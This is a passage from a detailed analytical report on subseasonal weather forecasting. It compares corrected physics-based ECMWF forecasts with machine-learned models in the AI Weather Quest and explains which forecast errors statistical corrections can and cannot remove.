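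LP's model, LPM, is much simpler than MicroDuet. Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center described it in ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar*. LPM calculates two sets of probabilities from ECMWF's ensemble, one with the ECMWF model's own thresholds, as in routine debiasing, and one with thresholds from ERA5. It then takes a weighted average of the two sets. Before applying the ERA5 thresholds, LPM subtracts the average error from the temperature and pressure forecasts, using the past four weeks for temperature and the past three for pressure. It doesn't adjust precipitation this way.

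The table gives Lu's winter scores for LPM and for ECMWF's physics-based forecast, with a simple average of the three variables in the last row.

| Variable | LPM, week 3 | ECMWF, week 3 | LPM, week 4 | ECMWF, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Precipitation | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |
| Average | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

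Precipitation accounts for about three-quarters of LPM's lead in week 3 and nearly all of it in week 4. For precipitation, LPM only blends two sets of probabilities from the same ensemble, with no learned correction. As in the nine-year test, routine debiasing appears to lower ECMWF's precipitation score, and LPM gains by partly undoing the debiasing. Debiased ECMWF is therefore a weak baseline for precipitation, and a forecast can beat it by a wide margin without machine learning.

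The scores also make MicroEnsemble's claim to have doubled the skill of debiased ECMWF more plausible. Over both weeks of the winter season, LPM averaged 0.051 and ECMWF averaged 0.030. MicroDuet ranked above LPM, so its score could have been about twice ECMWF's. That would be a gain of about 0.03, much of it from precipitation.

Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) analysed autumn and winter together in *The AI Weather Quest* and found that MicroDuet significantly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for all variables in both weeks. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the weekly differences between two models by size and checks whether one model's wins outweigh its losses, so a few very good weeks can't decide the result on their own. But the test assumes the 26 weeks are independent, which they may not be.

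### Spring to autumn 2026

In spring, MicroEnsemble did not repeat its success. A team called CLINT led the first rankings for week 3, according to ECMWF's *MAM leaderboards are out!*. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* names CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers for the full season but doesn't give their order or scores. The MicroEnsemble team reports on its competition page, ECMWF's *MicroEnsemble*, that "an issue with input data sources" led it to submit sub-optimal forecasts that season.

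The spring result is therefore weak evidence about how well PBC works with correct data. But anyone who relied on MicroDuet that season would have received the poor forecasts. Tests on past years use complete archives, so they can't reveal this kind of failure. The team also says that it got access to ECMWF's forecasts so late that it had to prepare every entry at the weekend.

ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) lists CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and CLINT as the three teams due to present at the end-of-year webinar on 24 September. That suggests MicroEnsemble still did well over the year as a whole, but the announcement does not identify the winner of the summer season.

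The autumn 2026 season has not finished yet. ECMWF's *Competition Structure* gives 5 November as the start of the season's last forecast, whose fourth week ends on 6 December. Under the usual schedule, ECMWF will publish the final scores on 11 December.

More than 45 teams competed during the first year. In its newsletter, ECMWF (2026) concluded that post-processing and combining several models were both valuable, and that more models beat climatology as the year went on. After the first season, it had attributed this increase to model development, because the scores of three models that took part throughout had stayed stable.

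ECMWF's later *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes most of the increase to new models. Among models that had taken part in at least 80% of weeks, the number beating climatology stayed fairly constant, so there is little sign that the established models improved much during the year. ECMWF also found periods of especially high skill during recent heatwaves and the current swing in tropical Pacific temperatures, so a better score in one season may just mean that the weather was easier to predict.

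### How the fully learned entries did

The learned models lost despite having the most entries. Among the models that qualified for the overall ranking in the first two seasons, Talib and colleagues counted 19 that used no physics-based forecast, eight that post-processed one and seven hybrids that combined physics-based forecasts with past observations. The best of the 19, ECMWF's AIFShera, significantly beat the centre's physics-based ensemble only for precipitation.

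Schloer and colleagues entered AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 under the name AIFSgaia. They compared its forecasts over 29 weeks, from mid-August 2025 to mid-February 2026, with those of the IFS and FuXi-S2S, which CMAandFDU entered as Fengshun. AIFSgaia had the highest average score over the three variables, narrowly ahead of the IFS and significantly ahead of FuXi-S2S. The order differed by variable:

- For temperature, the IFS scored highest in both weeks.
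- For pressure, AIFSgaia and the IFS were about equal, and AIFSgaia beat FuXi-S2S.
- For precipitation, FuXi-S2S scored highest in both weeks, and AIFSgaia significantly beat the IFS in week 3.

AIFSgaia's narrow lead over the IFS may come from its larger ensemble. It ran 200 members, while Schloer and colleagues describe the IFS ensemble as having 51. When there is little signal, random variation lowers the skill score of a 200-member ensemble by about 0.015 less than that of a 51-member ensemble. That difference is large compared with the IFS's winter averages of 0.044 and 0.017. If the IFS scores came from the 101 members that ECMWF now runs, the difference would be only 0.005, but that could still matter in a close comparison. A larger ensemble does benefit users, but a lead due to ensemble size is not evidence that the learned model simulates the weather better.

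AIFSgaia did better than the IFS over Europe and much of Eurasia for temperature and pressure, and worse over the tropical Pacific. Schloer and colleagues warn that these regional results are noisy because the sample is short. AIFShera predicted three cold spells in January 2026 relatively well, according to ECMWF. But the organisers chose these cases after the cold had occurred, so the cases don't show how often the model gave false alarms.

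FuXi-S2S led on precipitation despite starting from older data. ERA5 arrives with a delay, so CMAandFDU start the model from Monday's conditions instead of Thursday's. The model therefore has to predict 22–28 days ahead to cover days 19–25 after Thursday.

Models designed for shorter forecasts can do much worse. Fahamu, a team at a regional climate centre in Kenya, ran ECMWF's medium-range learned ensemble out to week 4. Its weekly temperature scores in autumn were between −0.19 and 0.08, but its precipitation scores were between −1.5 and −1.0. A forecaster who always gave the wettest bin a probability of 100% everywhere would score −1.5. Noise alone could not lower the scores that far, so Fahamu's precipitation forecasts must have had a very large bias or a processing error.

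### Does a physics-based forecast add anything to a learned one?

CMAandFDU's entries allow a more controlled comparison than the overall ranking. FengshunAdjust combines three versions of the team's learned model, and FengshunHybrid adds ECMWF's physics-based forecast to the same combination. In autumn 2025, the hybrid did better in week 3, but the purely learned version did better in week 4.

This suggests the physics-based forecast still adds information in week 3 and may add little by week 4. Dong and Mengaldo's tests of S2S-JEPA showed a similar shift for temperature, with ECMWF clearly ahead in week 3 and level in week 4. The CMAandFDU evidence is limited because it covers only 13 weeks and the result depends on how the team weighted the two sources. FengshunAdjust also had two very poor pressure forecasts, which could have decided a close comparison over so few weeks.

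### PBC against FuXi-S2S on past forecasts

The corrected physics-based forecast had a much clearer advantage in a longer comparison, in which Guan and colleagues scored PBC-corrected ECMWF and FuXi-S2S over 2017–2021. PBC-corrected ECMWF had higher skill for every variable in both weeks, and it beat FuXi-S2S in 99–100% of grid cells for temperature, 97–99% for precipitation and 96–100% for pressure.

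The two models did not forecast exactly the same weeks. ECMWF's scored weeks began on Mondays and Fridays, while FuXi-S2S's began on other days for most of the period. Each model produced more than 500 forecasts over the same five years, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain such a consistent difference in scores.

The difference in correction matters more. The researchers gave FuXi-S2S only a version of the routine correction, with thresholds from its own hindcasts for 2002–2016. PBC kept learning from new data throughout the test, while FuXi-S2S stayed fixed. The comparison is fair for a user choosing between the two finished forecasts, but showing that ECMWF's physics-based model is a better starting point than FuXi-S2S would require applying PBC to both.

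### Was it the physics or the correction?

The same problem affects the competition. MicroDuet and AIFSgaia differ in both the underlying model and the correction:

| Underlying model | Routine correction | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | Debiased ECMWF | MicroDuet |
| Fully learned | AIFSgaia | PBC-corrected AIFS-SUBS (not entered) |

Debiased ECMWF and AIFSgaia had almost the same average score, despite completely different underlying models. MicroDuet starts from the same ensemble as debiased ECMWF but beat it by a wide margin, so the correction explains MicroDuet's success better than the physics does.

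A corrected learned model might have done well too. When Guan and colleagues applied PBC to AIFS-SUBS forecasts from 2025, average skill rose from 0.03 to about 0.06. LPM, the winter runner-up, averaged 0.051, but on different dates, so these scores don't show which model would have won. The main published tests also cover different periods, 2016–2024 for PBC-corrected ECMWF and 2025 for PBC-corrected AIFS-SUBS. Most of the earlier years are unsuitable for testing AIFS-SUBS because it trained on them. Scoring both corrected models on the same weeks of 2025 would be a fairer test.

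One season is also a small sample. ECMWF's winter scores for temperature and pressure were only about a third to two-thirds of its nine-year averages. If the skill of an unchanged forecasting system can vary this much, a difference of 0.01 between two models in one season is weak evidence of which is better in the long run. MicroDuet's lead over debiased ECMWF held in both seasons and agrees with the nine-year test, so it is more secure than MicroDuet's narrow lead over LPM.

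### ECMWF's several roles

ECMWF organises the Quest, scores the entries, supplies the forecasts that MicroDuet corrects, and enters its own learned models. Joshua Talib, who helps run the Quest, and his ECMWF colleague Jakob Schloer co-wrote both the PBC paper and the analysis that found MicroDuet significantly better than ECMWF's ensemble. That analysis is therefore not independent of the PBC team.

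There is little reason to think this affected the ranking. Neither Schloer nor Talib is on the list of MicroEnsemble's ten members, and Schloer presented AIFS, a competing team, at the winter webinar. A bias towards ECMWF's own models would have worked against MicroDuet. Two competitors, Soukayna Mouatadid of MicroEnsemble and Bo Lu of CMAandFDU, also sit on the Quest's advisory board, so MicroEnsemble is not the only team represented there.

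The published data offer a stronger safeguard. ECMWF makes its scoring scripts public and released the submitted forecasts after each season in the first year, so outsiders can recalculate the results, though perhaps not exactly. MicroEnsemble tried to reproduce the official observations from public data and always found a significant difference, because it had no access to the internal archive ECMWF uses.

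Some changes for the second year will make the two routes easier to compare. ECMWF plans to label each model on the public rankings as data-driven, post-processing or hybrid, and to add regional scores. It will also score forecasts of the MJO and tropical storms, starting with the winter season that began on 12 November. The organisers plan to include an average of the fully learned models as a benchmark from winter 2027. Readers could then compare it with the six-centre physics-based ensemble, which only MicroDuet beat for all three variables in winter 2025–26.

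## Which forecast errors can a correction remove, and which can it not?

MicroDuet's success in the AI Weather Quest came more from correction than from the choice of underlying model. A correction can remove errors that recur, but it can't supply information missing from all of its inputs.

### Reliability and resolution

Forecasters separate these two problems by splitting the Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts for a yes-or-no event, into three parts:

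Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, describe forecasts as reliable if an event happens with frequency p over the many cases in which its forecast probability was p. The reliability error is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and that frequency. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases in which the event is likely from those in which it is unlikely. It is the average squared difference between the event's overall frequency, o, and its frequency in each group of cases that received the same forecast. Uncertainty is o(1 − o), so it depends only on the weather.

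Climatology has no resolution, because it gives the same probability every time. It also has no reliability error, provided that the event keeps its historical frequency. The skill relative to climatology is therefore

skill = (resolution − reliability error) ÷ uncertainty

Suppose a place has a very wet week 30% of the time when the tropical Pacific is warm and 10% of the time when it is cool, and each condition holds half the time. The overall frequency is then 20%, and the uncertainty is 0.16. The table compares four forecasts.

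| Forecast | Warm Pacific | Cool Pacific | Reliability error | Resolution | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 50% | 30% | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.19 |
| Biased model minus 20 points | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Overconfident model | 40% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Corrected model plus recent weather | 38% or 28% | 18% or 8% | 0 | 0.0116 | 0.07 |

The biased model separates the two conditions correctly but scores well below climatology. Subtracting its 20-point bias raises the skill from −0.19 to 0.06. Any other constant shift would leave a reliability error. No rule that uses only this model's probabilities can do better, because the model gives just two different values, and 30% and 10% are already the best replacements for them.

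The overconfident model is right on average, so a constant shift can't improve it. A regression that halves its forecasts' departures from 20% raises the model's skill to 0.06. Persistence++, unlike Debias++, can make this kind of adjustment.

Persistence++ can improve the forecast further because it adds recent observations. In the last row, a very wet week in the latest observations, which occurs in one case in five, raises the chance of another by 10 percentage points, whatever the state of the Pacific. The forecast now separates four groups of cases instead of two, which increases the resolution. The gain in skill equals the square of the correlation between the recent week and the target week. That correlation is 0.1 here, so the gain is only 0.01.

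A shift can also increase resolution if it varies from place to place. If the true chances are 30% and 10% in each of two regions, a model might forecast them correctly in one region but give 50% and 30% in the other. Across both regions, a forecast of 30% could then mean a true chance of either 30% or 10%. Correcting each region separately removes this ambiguity and raises the combined resolution from 0.005 to 0.01. PBC corrects each grid cell separately and, through Debias++, each time of year.

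The same reasoning applies to the RPS, which is a sum of four Brier scores. Guan and colleagues report total scores and bias maps but do not split the scores into reliability and resolution, so their results don't show how much of PBC's gain came from better-calibrated probabilities rather than new information.

### Errors that cancel in the average

Some recurring errors depend on conditions that the correction does not take into account. Suppose a model overstates the chance of a very wet week by 10 points in half of the phases of the MJO, the slow-moving band of tropical rainfall, and understates it by 10 points in the other half. The average error is zero, so Debias++ would leave the forecast unchanged, even though the error lowers skill by about 0.06. PBC has no input for the MJO's phase. Persistence++ could remove part of the error only if recent local weather indicated the phase.

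Roberts and Vitart make the same distinction. A forecast can pass reliability tests over all cases and still be unreliable within a subset, such as one weather regime. Correcting for every regime would require enough past cases of each, and their results show how misleading a small sample can be.

One study examined forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a pattern of high and low pressure that affects weather across Europe. For each lead time, it compared how well the average of ECMWF's ensemble correlated with the real NAO and with the ensemble's own members. In a reliable model, the two correlations should be equal. In forecasts from 80 start dates between 2001 and 2020, the ratio of the first to the second was above 1 at some lead times, as if the model's signal were too weak. For winter averages over days 16–45, the ratio was about 1.5.

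A correction trained on those forecasts would strengthen the signal. But in a larger set of forecasts, made with a coarser version of the model from 3,120 start dates between 1959 and 2023, the ratio for daily values was close to 1 at every subseasonal lead time. Some of the apparent error was therefore probably due to chance. A correction learned from PBC's 20 years of hindcasts could also end up correcting for errors that arose by chance.

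### Correcting a fully learned model

PBC doubled the average RPSS of AIFS-SUBS in 2025, from 0.03 to about 0.06, even though AIFS-SUBS already has smaller biases than ECMWF's physics-based model. The two models have similar skill once both are debiased.

The baseline of 0.03 already included the routine correction, which takes its thresholds from the learned model's own hindcasts. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than correcting a simple shift in the model's climate. PBC can weaken exaggerated signals, add recent observations and allow for warming. It can also reduce the effect of random variation between members. With 100 members, AIFS-SUBS loses about 0.01 to this variation when there is little signal.

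The gain over debiased ECMWF in the nine-year test was similar, at about 0.03 for temperature, 0.02 for pressure and 0.07 for precipitation, or 0.04 on average. The physics-based and learned models work very differently, so similar gains suggest that PBC mostly corrects problems that the two share. The evidence is limited, however, because the AIFS-SUBS test covers a single year. Its 179 target dates overlap so much that they contain only about 52 separate weeks.

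A learned model's hindcasts may cover years it trained on, a problem that physics-based models largely avoid. The correction for 2025 relies on hindcasts for 2005–2024, and AIFS-SUBS had trained on 15 of those 20 years. If it forecasts those 15 years better than new ones, the hindcasts will understate its errors, and Persistence++ will give its forecasts too much weight.

The effect may be small, because AIFS-SUBS trained on forecasts of at most three days and could hardly memorise what happened in week 4. Schloer and colleagues found that the model reproduced the MJO's effect on tropical storms almost equally well in the training years and in the five years they left out, but that test covers only one relationship. Correcting the model with hindcasts from the five excluded years alone would avoid the problem but leave very little data.

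### How PoET corrects a whole ensemble

*Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers* (Ben Bouallègue, Weyn and colleagues, 2023) describes PoET, which was designed for forecasts up to four days ahead. PoET takes all the members of an ensemble and produces the same number of corrected members.

The network is a U-Net with an attention layer at each level of detail. This layer compares each ensemble member's map with those of the other members, calculates how much weight to give each one, and uses the weighted information to adjust the original member. The network might therefore adjust an outlying member differently when the others agree closely than when they are widely spread. The comparison works for any number of members, so the network can train on small hindcast ensembles and then correct larger ones.

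Ben Bouallègue and colleagues compared PoET with a simple formula that corrects each member in turn:

corrected member = a + b × ensemble mean + c × (member − ensemble mean)

In the formula, a removes the average bias, b strengthens or weakens the signal, and c widens or narrows the ensemble. The formula and PoET each improved temperature forecasts by about 20%, with PoET slightly ahead. PoET improved precipitation forecasts by about 2%, and the formula by about 1%. Both methods helped in much the same places. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues concluded that for temperature PoET had mostly reproduced a local correction based on past averages, even though it took the whole map as input.

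For weeks 3 and 4, the PBC team built a larger version. It uses weekly values of all available variables from ECMWF's forecast and 36 fixed maps of features such as terrain, soil and vegetation. The team trained it on hindcasts for 2004–2022, used 2023 to choose between versions and tested it on 2024. A single network corrects temperature, pressure and other variables together, but a network trained only on precipitation did better for that variable.

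### A network that uses only the ensemble average

Mengist and Seo (*Improving Subseasonal to Seasonal Global 2-m Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts*, 2026) also corrected ECMWF's ensemble with a U-Net, but gave it much less information about the spread of possible outcomes. It uses 22 maps based on the ensemble average to predict the probabilities of below-normal, near-normal and above-normal weather. The network is a ResU-Net, which adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, making deep networks easier to train.

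| | PoET for weeks 3 and 4 | ResU-Net | PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast input | All members, many variables | Ensemble average, many variables | Probabilities for the target variable |
| Can use conditions elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses recent observations directly | No | No | Yes |
| Output | Corrected members | Probabilities for three bins | Probabilities for five bins |
| Training data | Hindcasts for 2004–2022 | Hindcasts for 2000–2019 | Updated daily |

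Mengist and Seo averaged the members because ECMWF's hindcasts had 11 and its forecasts had 51. Averaging does not fully remove the mismatch, because an average of 11 members is noisier than an average of 51. The network may therefore learn to give the forecast too little weight, as Persistence++ probably does. Averaging also discards the spread between members, which contains information about how uncertain a particular forecast is.

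They tested the network on 2020. Their week 3 covers days 15–21.

| Variable | Forecast | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | ECMWF | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.002 | −0.008 |
| | ResU-Net | 0.088 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| Precipitation | ECMWF | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.011 | −0.012 |
| | ResU-Net | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

ResU-Net beat climatology for both variables through week 6, which makes a learned correction for weeks 5 and 6 look more promising. However, its scores are not comparable with PBC's because they use three bins instead of five, a different observational record and only one year. ECMWF's probabilities also appear to use observed thresholds. If so, much of the improvement would come from removing ordinary bias.

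In an example forecast that Mengist and Seo mapped, the network's probabilities were smoother and less extreme than ECMWF's, as one would expect if much of the gain came from reducing overconfidence. The network also used information that PBC ignores. When Mengist and Seo shuffled the inputs one at a time, sea surface temperature was among the most important for both variables in weeks 4–6. Some of its value for predicting temperature may come from the warming trend, because oceans tend to be warmer in more recent years.

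### What small corrections add to a large network

PoET had already removed many of ECMWF's errors, so applying PBC to its output shows which errors PoET had left. In 2024, PBC improved all six of PoET's scores.

| Variable | RPSS of PoET | Change with PBC | Approximate gain in RPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.16–0.19 | +5–7% | 0.01 |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.08–0.10 | +15–23% | 0.02 |
| Precipitation | 0.03–0.04 | +68–98% | 0.03 |

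The percentage gains differ more than the absolute gains in RPSS because PoET's baseline was much higher for temperature than for precipitation. Precipitation improved most by both measures.

Debias++ alone improved every score, so PoET's probabilities still had recurring errors that a subtraction could remove. One reason may be that PoET adjusts temperatures, pressures and rainfall amounts, whereas PBC works directly on the probabilities that determine the RPSS. If PoET leaves a rainfall forecast 1 mm too high, the probabilities could change considerably in a dry place but would hardly change in a very wet one. PoET also uses the same parameters across the globe, so it may lose accuracy in one place to do better in others, whereas Debias++ calculates a separate average for every cell.

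Changing the ensemble size may cause another error, because PoET was trained on 10-member hindcasts and then used to correct 100-member forecasts. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) examines a widely used training score that is meant to give the same result on average for any ensemble size, but does so only if the members are independent draws from the same forecast distribution. Attention between members makes them depend on one another, so the score no longer has this property. A network tuned on 10 members may then give badly calibrated probabilities with 100. Roberts demonstrated the problem for networks of this general type, but nobody has shown how much it affects the subseasonal version of PoET.

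For precipitation, Persistence++ improved PoET more than Debias++ did. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the recent observations, which PoET doesn't receive. That is plausible, but Persistence++ also changes the strength of the signal and adds a climatology. Running it without the two weeks of observations would separate their effect from that of the other two changes.

PoET also extracted useful information that PBC did not. When the team chose forecasts for MicroDuet using 2024 scores, PBC-corrected PoET did better for pressure than either PBC-corrected ECMWF or the average of the two. If PoET had only removed errors that PBC could also remove, it should have made little difference. Pressure patterns extend over thousands of kilometres, so a network that uses the whole map has an advantage. For precipitation, PBC did better when applied directly to ECMWF, apparently because PoET's processing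 lost more useful information than it added. These choices rest on only about 105 overlapping weeks from one year, although MicroDuet's later results support them collectively.

### Which underlying model is better after correction?

Comparing models by their skill before correction can lead to choosing the worse one. Suppose the biased model from the example, which had a skill of −0.19, is compared with a perfectly reliable model that separates the cases less well. When the reliable model forecasts 28%, the event happens 28% of the time, and when it forecasts 12%, the event happens 12% of the time. Its skill is 0.04. Correction raises the biased model's skill to 0.06, which makes it the better choice, but doesn't improve the reliable model, because it has no error that a correction could remove.

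Guan and colleagues do not compare PBC-corrected ECMWF with PBC-corrected AIFS-SUBS on the same dates, so we can't tell from their scores which model contains more useful information.

The nearest evidence is MicroDuet's precipitation score of 0.06–0.07 in autumn 2025, which came from PBC-corrected ECMWF alone. PBC-corrected AIFS-SUBS has a similar score, but that figure covers the whole year and all three variables. If the team tested both corrected forecasts on the same weeks, it could also test their average. The average could beat both if the models make different errors, and the result would show whether a forecasting centre gains anything by running both models.

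### When past errors stop recurring

A learned correction relies on the future resembling its training data, which may stop being true as soon as the model is upgraded. Suppose an upgrade fixes the model in the earlier example, which overstated the chance of the driest bin by eight points, but the correction keeps subtracting eight points. The corrected forecast would then understate that chance by eight points, lowering the skill at that threshold by 0.04. Retraining on the new version's hindcasts prevents this, as long as they are available when the upgrade takes effect.

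Roberts and Vitart studied a model version that ECMWF used for only about 20 months, from October 2021 to June 2023. PBC's nine-year test spans several model upgrades. PBC still improved the forecasts overall, so enough of the errors persisted across upgrades or the new hindcasts allowed PBC to adapt. The published scores do not show whether performance fell after each upgrade.

PoET provides a more direct test. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues trained it on hindcasts from 2020 and applied it to forecasts from 2021, when ECMWF upgraded its model twice, once adding vertical levels to the ensemble. Without retraining, PoET still improved temperature forecasts by about 20% overall. But it made them worse in parts of South America, Africa and Australia, where some bias remained after correction. In places the bias had changed sign, and the team attributes this to weather patterns in 2021 that differed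 from those in the training years. Unusual weather, as well as an upgrade, can therefore make a correction fail locally. These tests covered only the first four days, when chance causes much less of the error than it does later.

A change in starting data alone can alter a learned model's errors. Schloer and colleagues fine-tuned a version of AIFS-SUBS on ECMWF's operational analyses, then tested it on forecasts started from ERA5. It scored slightly below the version trained only on ERA5, which they attribute to the mismatch between the fine-tuning and starting data. Hindcasts started from one source may likewise be a poor guide to the errors of forecasts started from another.

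Warming is more gradual, and PBC can correct for much of it. The midpoint of the 20 years that set the thresholds is about ten years before the forecast. If a place warms by 0.3 °C a decade, its weather is always about 0.3 °C warmer than in the period that set the thresholds. The warmest bin then occurs more than 20% of the time, and the excess is roughly the same every year. PBC can learn this recurring error in the equal-odds forecast.

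Faster warming would make the correction less accurate, but not by much. If the gap grew from 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations of weekly temperature over 20 years, the warmest bin would occur in about 29% of weeks on average over the period, but in 33% by the end. A correction based on the average would then be four percentage points too low, which would reduce skill at that threshold by about 0.01.

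### How much of the skill is just the warming trend?

In a warming climate, a forecaster could beat the equal-odds baseline without a weather model by giving the warm bins the same extra probability every week. The table shows how well this forecast would do if weekly temperatures followed a normal distribution and the forecaster knew the new frequency of each bin exactly.

| Warming since the threshold period | Weeks in coldest bin | Weeks in warmest bin | RPSS of a constant forecast |
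|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 17% | 23% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 15% | 26% | 0.02 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 13% | 29% | 0.05 |
| 0.6 standard deviations | 7% | 40% | 0.18 |

The effect of 0.3 °C of warming depends on how variable the weather is. The constant forecast scores only 0.01 where weekly temperatures have a standard deviation of 3 °C, as they might in a continental winter, but 0.05 where the standard deviation is 1 °C, as it might be in the tropics. The higher score is at least half of debiased ECMWF's global temperature score of 0.07–0.10.

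A single warm year can have a larger effect. PoET's temperature scores of 0.16–0.19 come from 2024, then the warmest year on record. A constant forecast could reach 0.18 if the warmest bin occurred in 40% of weeks, although the forecaster would have to know in advance how warm the year would be. A shift of less than a quarter of a standard deviation from the 2000–2019 climate used to set the thresholds would be enough for a constant forecast to match ResU-Net's week-6 temperature score of 0.031.

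Dong and Mengaldo compared S2S-JEPA with ECMWF after subtracting separate linear trends from the forecast and observed temperatures, so that long-term warming would not count as skill. They did this before setting the thresholds. ECMWF then scored 0.092 in week 3, 0.049 in week 4 and 0.040 in week 5.

Dong and Mengaldo's weeks start a few days earlier than those in the PBC tests. Interpolating their scores to the PBC weeks gives about 0.07 and 0.045, compared with 0.10 and 0.07 for debiased ECMWF in the PBC study, if the 0.10 belongs to week 3. On this rough comparison, a quarter to a third of ECMWF's apparent temperature skill could come from the trend. But Dong and Mengaldo tested late 2023 to 2025 instead of 2016–2024 and used a score that doesn't penalise small ensembles, so the true share could be quite different.

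The PBC paper does not test how much of PBC's skill comes from the warming trend. It reports no detrended scores, even though Guan and colleagues designed Persistence++ partly to account for shifts in climate. Both Persistence++ and Debias++ can shift forecasts towards warmer conditions for reasons unrelated to the coming week's weather, Persistence++ through its climatology and Debias++ through the observed frequencies it corrects towards.

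PBC's improvement over debiased ECMWF need not come mostly from long-term trends. ECMWF's forecasts start from today's warmer conditions, while its model thresholds come from hindcasts for earlier years, so the debiased forecast should already be shifted toward warmer outcomes. PBC gains from the trend only where that shift is too small or too large. PBC also improved pressure skill by 16–32%, even though Dong and Mengaldo describe long-term pressure trends as relatively weak, which suggests that some of the skill has other sources.

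Guan and colleagues could check this by scoring PBC against the observed frequencies of the past 20 years instead of against 20% for each bin. PBC already calculates these frequencies, and the code is public. The result would show how much skill remains once the baseline includes the trend.

Removing a fitted trend is harder because the trend itself is uncertain. If weekly temperature has a standard deviation of 3 °C, a trend fitted to one calendar week over 20 years has a standard error of about 1.2 °C a decade, several times the warming in the example. For this reason, Dong and Mengaldo urge caution about their detrended precipitation scores, which favour S2S-JEPA in weeks 5 and 6.

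A forecast that includes the trend is useful to someone who still plans with an old climatology. An energy company that expects a normal winter will buy too much gas if winters have become milder. But the company could correct that mistake with a table of recent temperatures, so a subseasonal forecast is worth paying for only if it also identifies which weeks will be colder or warmer than the new normal.

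## What does each route need, cost and deliver?

Whether a forecast is worth paying for also depends on what it costs to produce and whether it answers the user's question. PBC needs very little computing, but somebody has to run the model it corrects. AIFS-SUBS uses a small fraction of the energy of the long physics-based forecast it replaces, but still depends on physics-based models for its training data and starting conditions.

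### What each system takes from physics-based models

PBC needs a current ensemble forecast, about 20 years of hindcasts from the same model and a record of the weather up to the past week. ERA5 arrives with a delay, so a centre issuing daily PBC forecasts would need another source for the most recent days.

The hindcasts account for about half of the computing. ECMWF runs 220 of them (11 members for each of 20 years) roughly every second day, or about 110 a day, compared with 101 members for the daily forecast. AIFS-SUBS needs hindcasts too, because forecasters still have to correct its biases.

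| System | Long physics-based forecast | Physics-based analysis to start from | Reanalysis for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC-corrected ECMWF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIFS-SUBS, with or without PBC | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI-DOP, an experimental ECMWF system | No | No | No |

Tom Beucler and colleagues argue in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling". Researchers train and score the best learned models on the same reanalyses. The models' starting conditions generally come from fitting a physics-based model to observations. Many successful subseasonal systems, including MicroDuet, also take a physics-based forecast as input. If physics-based modelling deteriorated, so would the training data, starting conditions and benchmarks.

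The ERA5 reanalysis has a known warm bias in the lower stratosphere for 2000–2006, so when training AIFS-SUBS, Schloer and colleagues replaced its upper levels for those years with a corrected version. A network trained on the original data could have learned this bias as if it were real weather. Reanalysis also leaves out much information. ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations, according to ECMWF slides.

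The argument is convincing for today's systems, but it supports some kinds of physics-based modelling more than others. ECMWF makes each analysis by combining observations with a short-range physics-based forecast. A centre could therefore stop running its six-week physics-based ensemble and still start AIFS-SUBS every day.

The long physics-based forecasts are also worth keeping because, as Beucler and colleagues note, learned weather models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which lie outside their training data. Guan and colleagues describe PBC as a post-processing tool, not a substitute for improving the model it corrects.

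### Forecasting directly from observations

AI-DOP (Artificial Intelligence Direct Observation Prediction) is ECMWF's attempt to forecast without an analysis or a reanalysis. Its networks learn from past satellite measurements and readings from weather stations, ships, aircraft and balloons, and predict future observations of the same kinds. *GraphDOP* (2024) describes an early version that has no reanalysis or physics-based forecast in its inputs or outputs. AI-DOP is therefore end-to-end in the wider sense, from raw observations to forecast.

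ECMWF now runs a prototype in real time. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (3 November 2026), the network steps through the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows to establish a starting state. It can produce a forecast within minutes of the last observations arriving. ECMWF runs two versions every day, one on a grid of about 100 km and the other about 30 km. Both use only some of the available observations.

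*AI-DOP* compared ten-day forecasts from GraphDOP and the IFS for June 2022, checking both against observations. For temperature near the ground in the northern mid-latitudes, GraphDOP's typical error started at 1.8 °C and the IFS's at 2.4 °C. GraphDOP stayed more accurate until day 4, and its wind forecasts near the ground were better out to day 10. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equal for the first 24–36 hours, after which the IFS was more accurate, especially for pressure patterns and high-level winds.

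The scoring probably favoured GraphDOP because its developers trained it to minimise squared error, which encourages smooth forecasts, and then scored it on the same kind of error. Some of its lead for wind at day 10 may therefore come from smoothing. The IFS's lead higher in the atmosphere is more convincing because it came despite this disadvantage. The comparison also covered only June, and GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter.

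These tests stop at day 10, well short of week 3. A subseasonal version would need an ensemble and a way to stay accurate over many more steps. It would also need hindcasts, but the mix of satellites has changed greatly in 20 years. A hindcast for 2006 would start with data from different instruments than today's forecast does, so its errors might be a poor guide to current ones.

Beucler and colleagues also point out that even systems driven by observations rely on products that contain physical modelling. For example, AI-DOP's inputs include satellite winds. Their producers track clouds from one image to the next and commonly use temperatures from a physics-based model to estimate the clouds' height.

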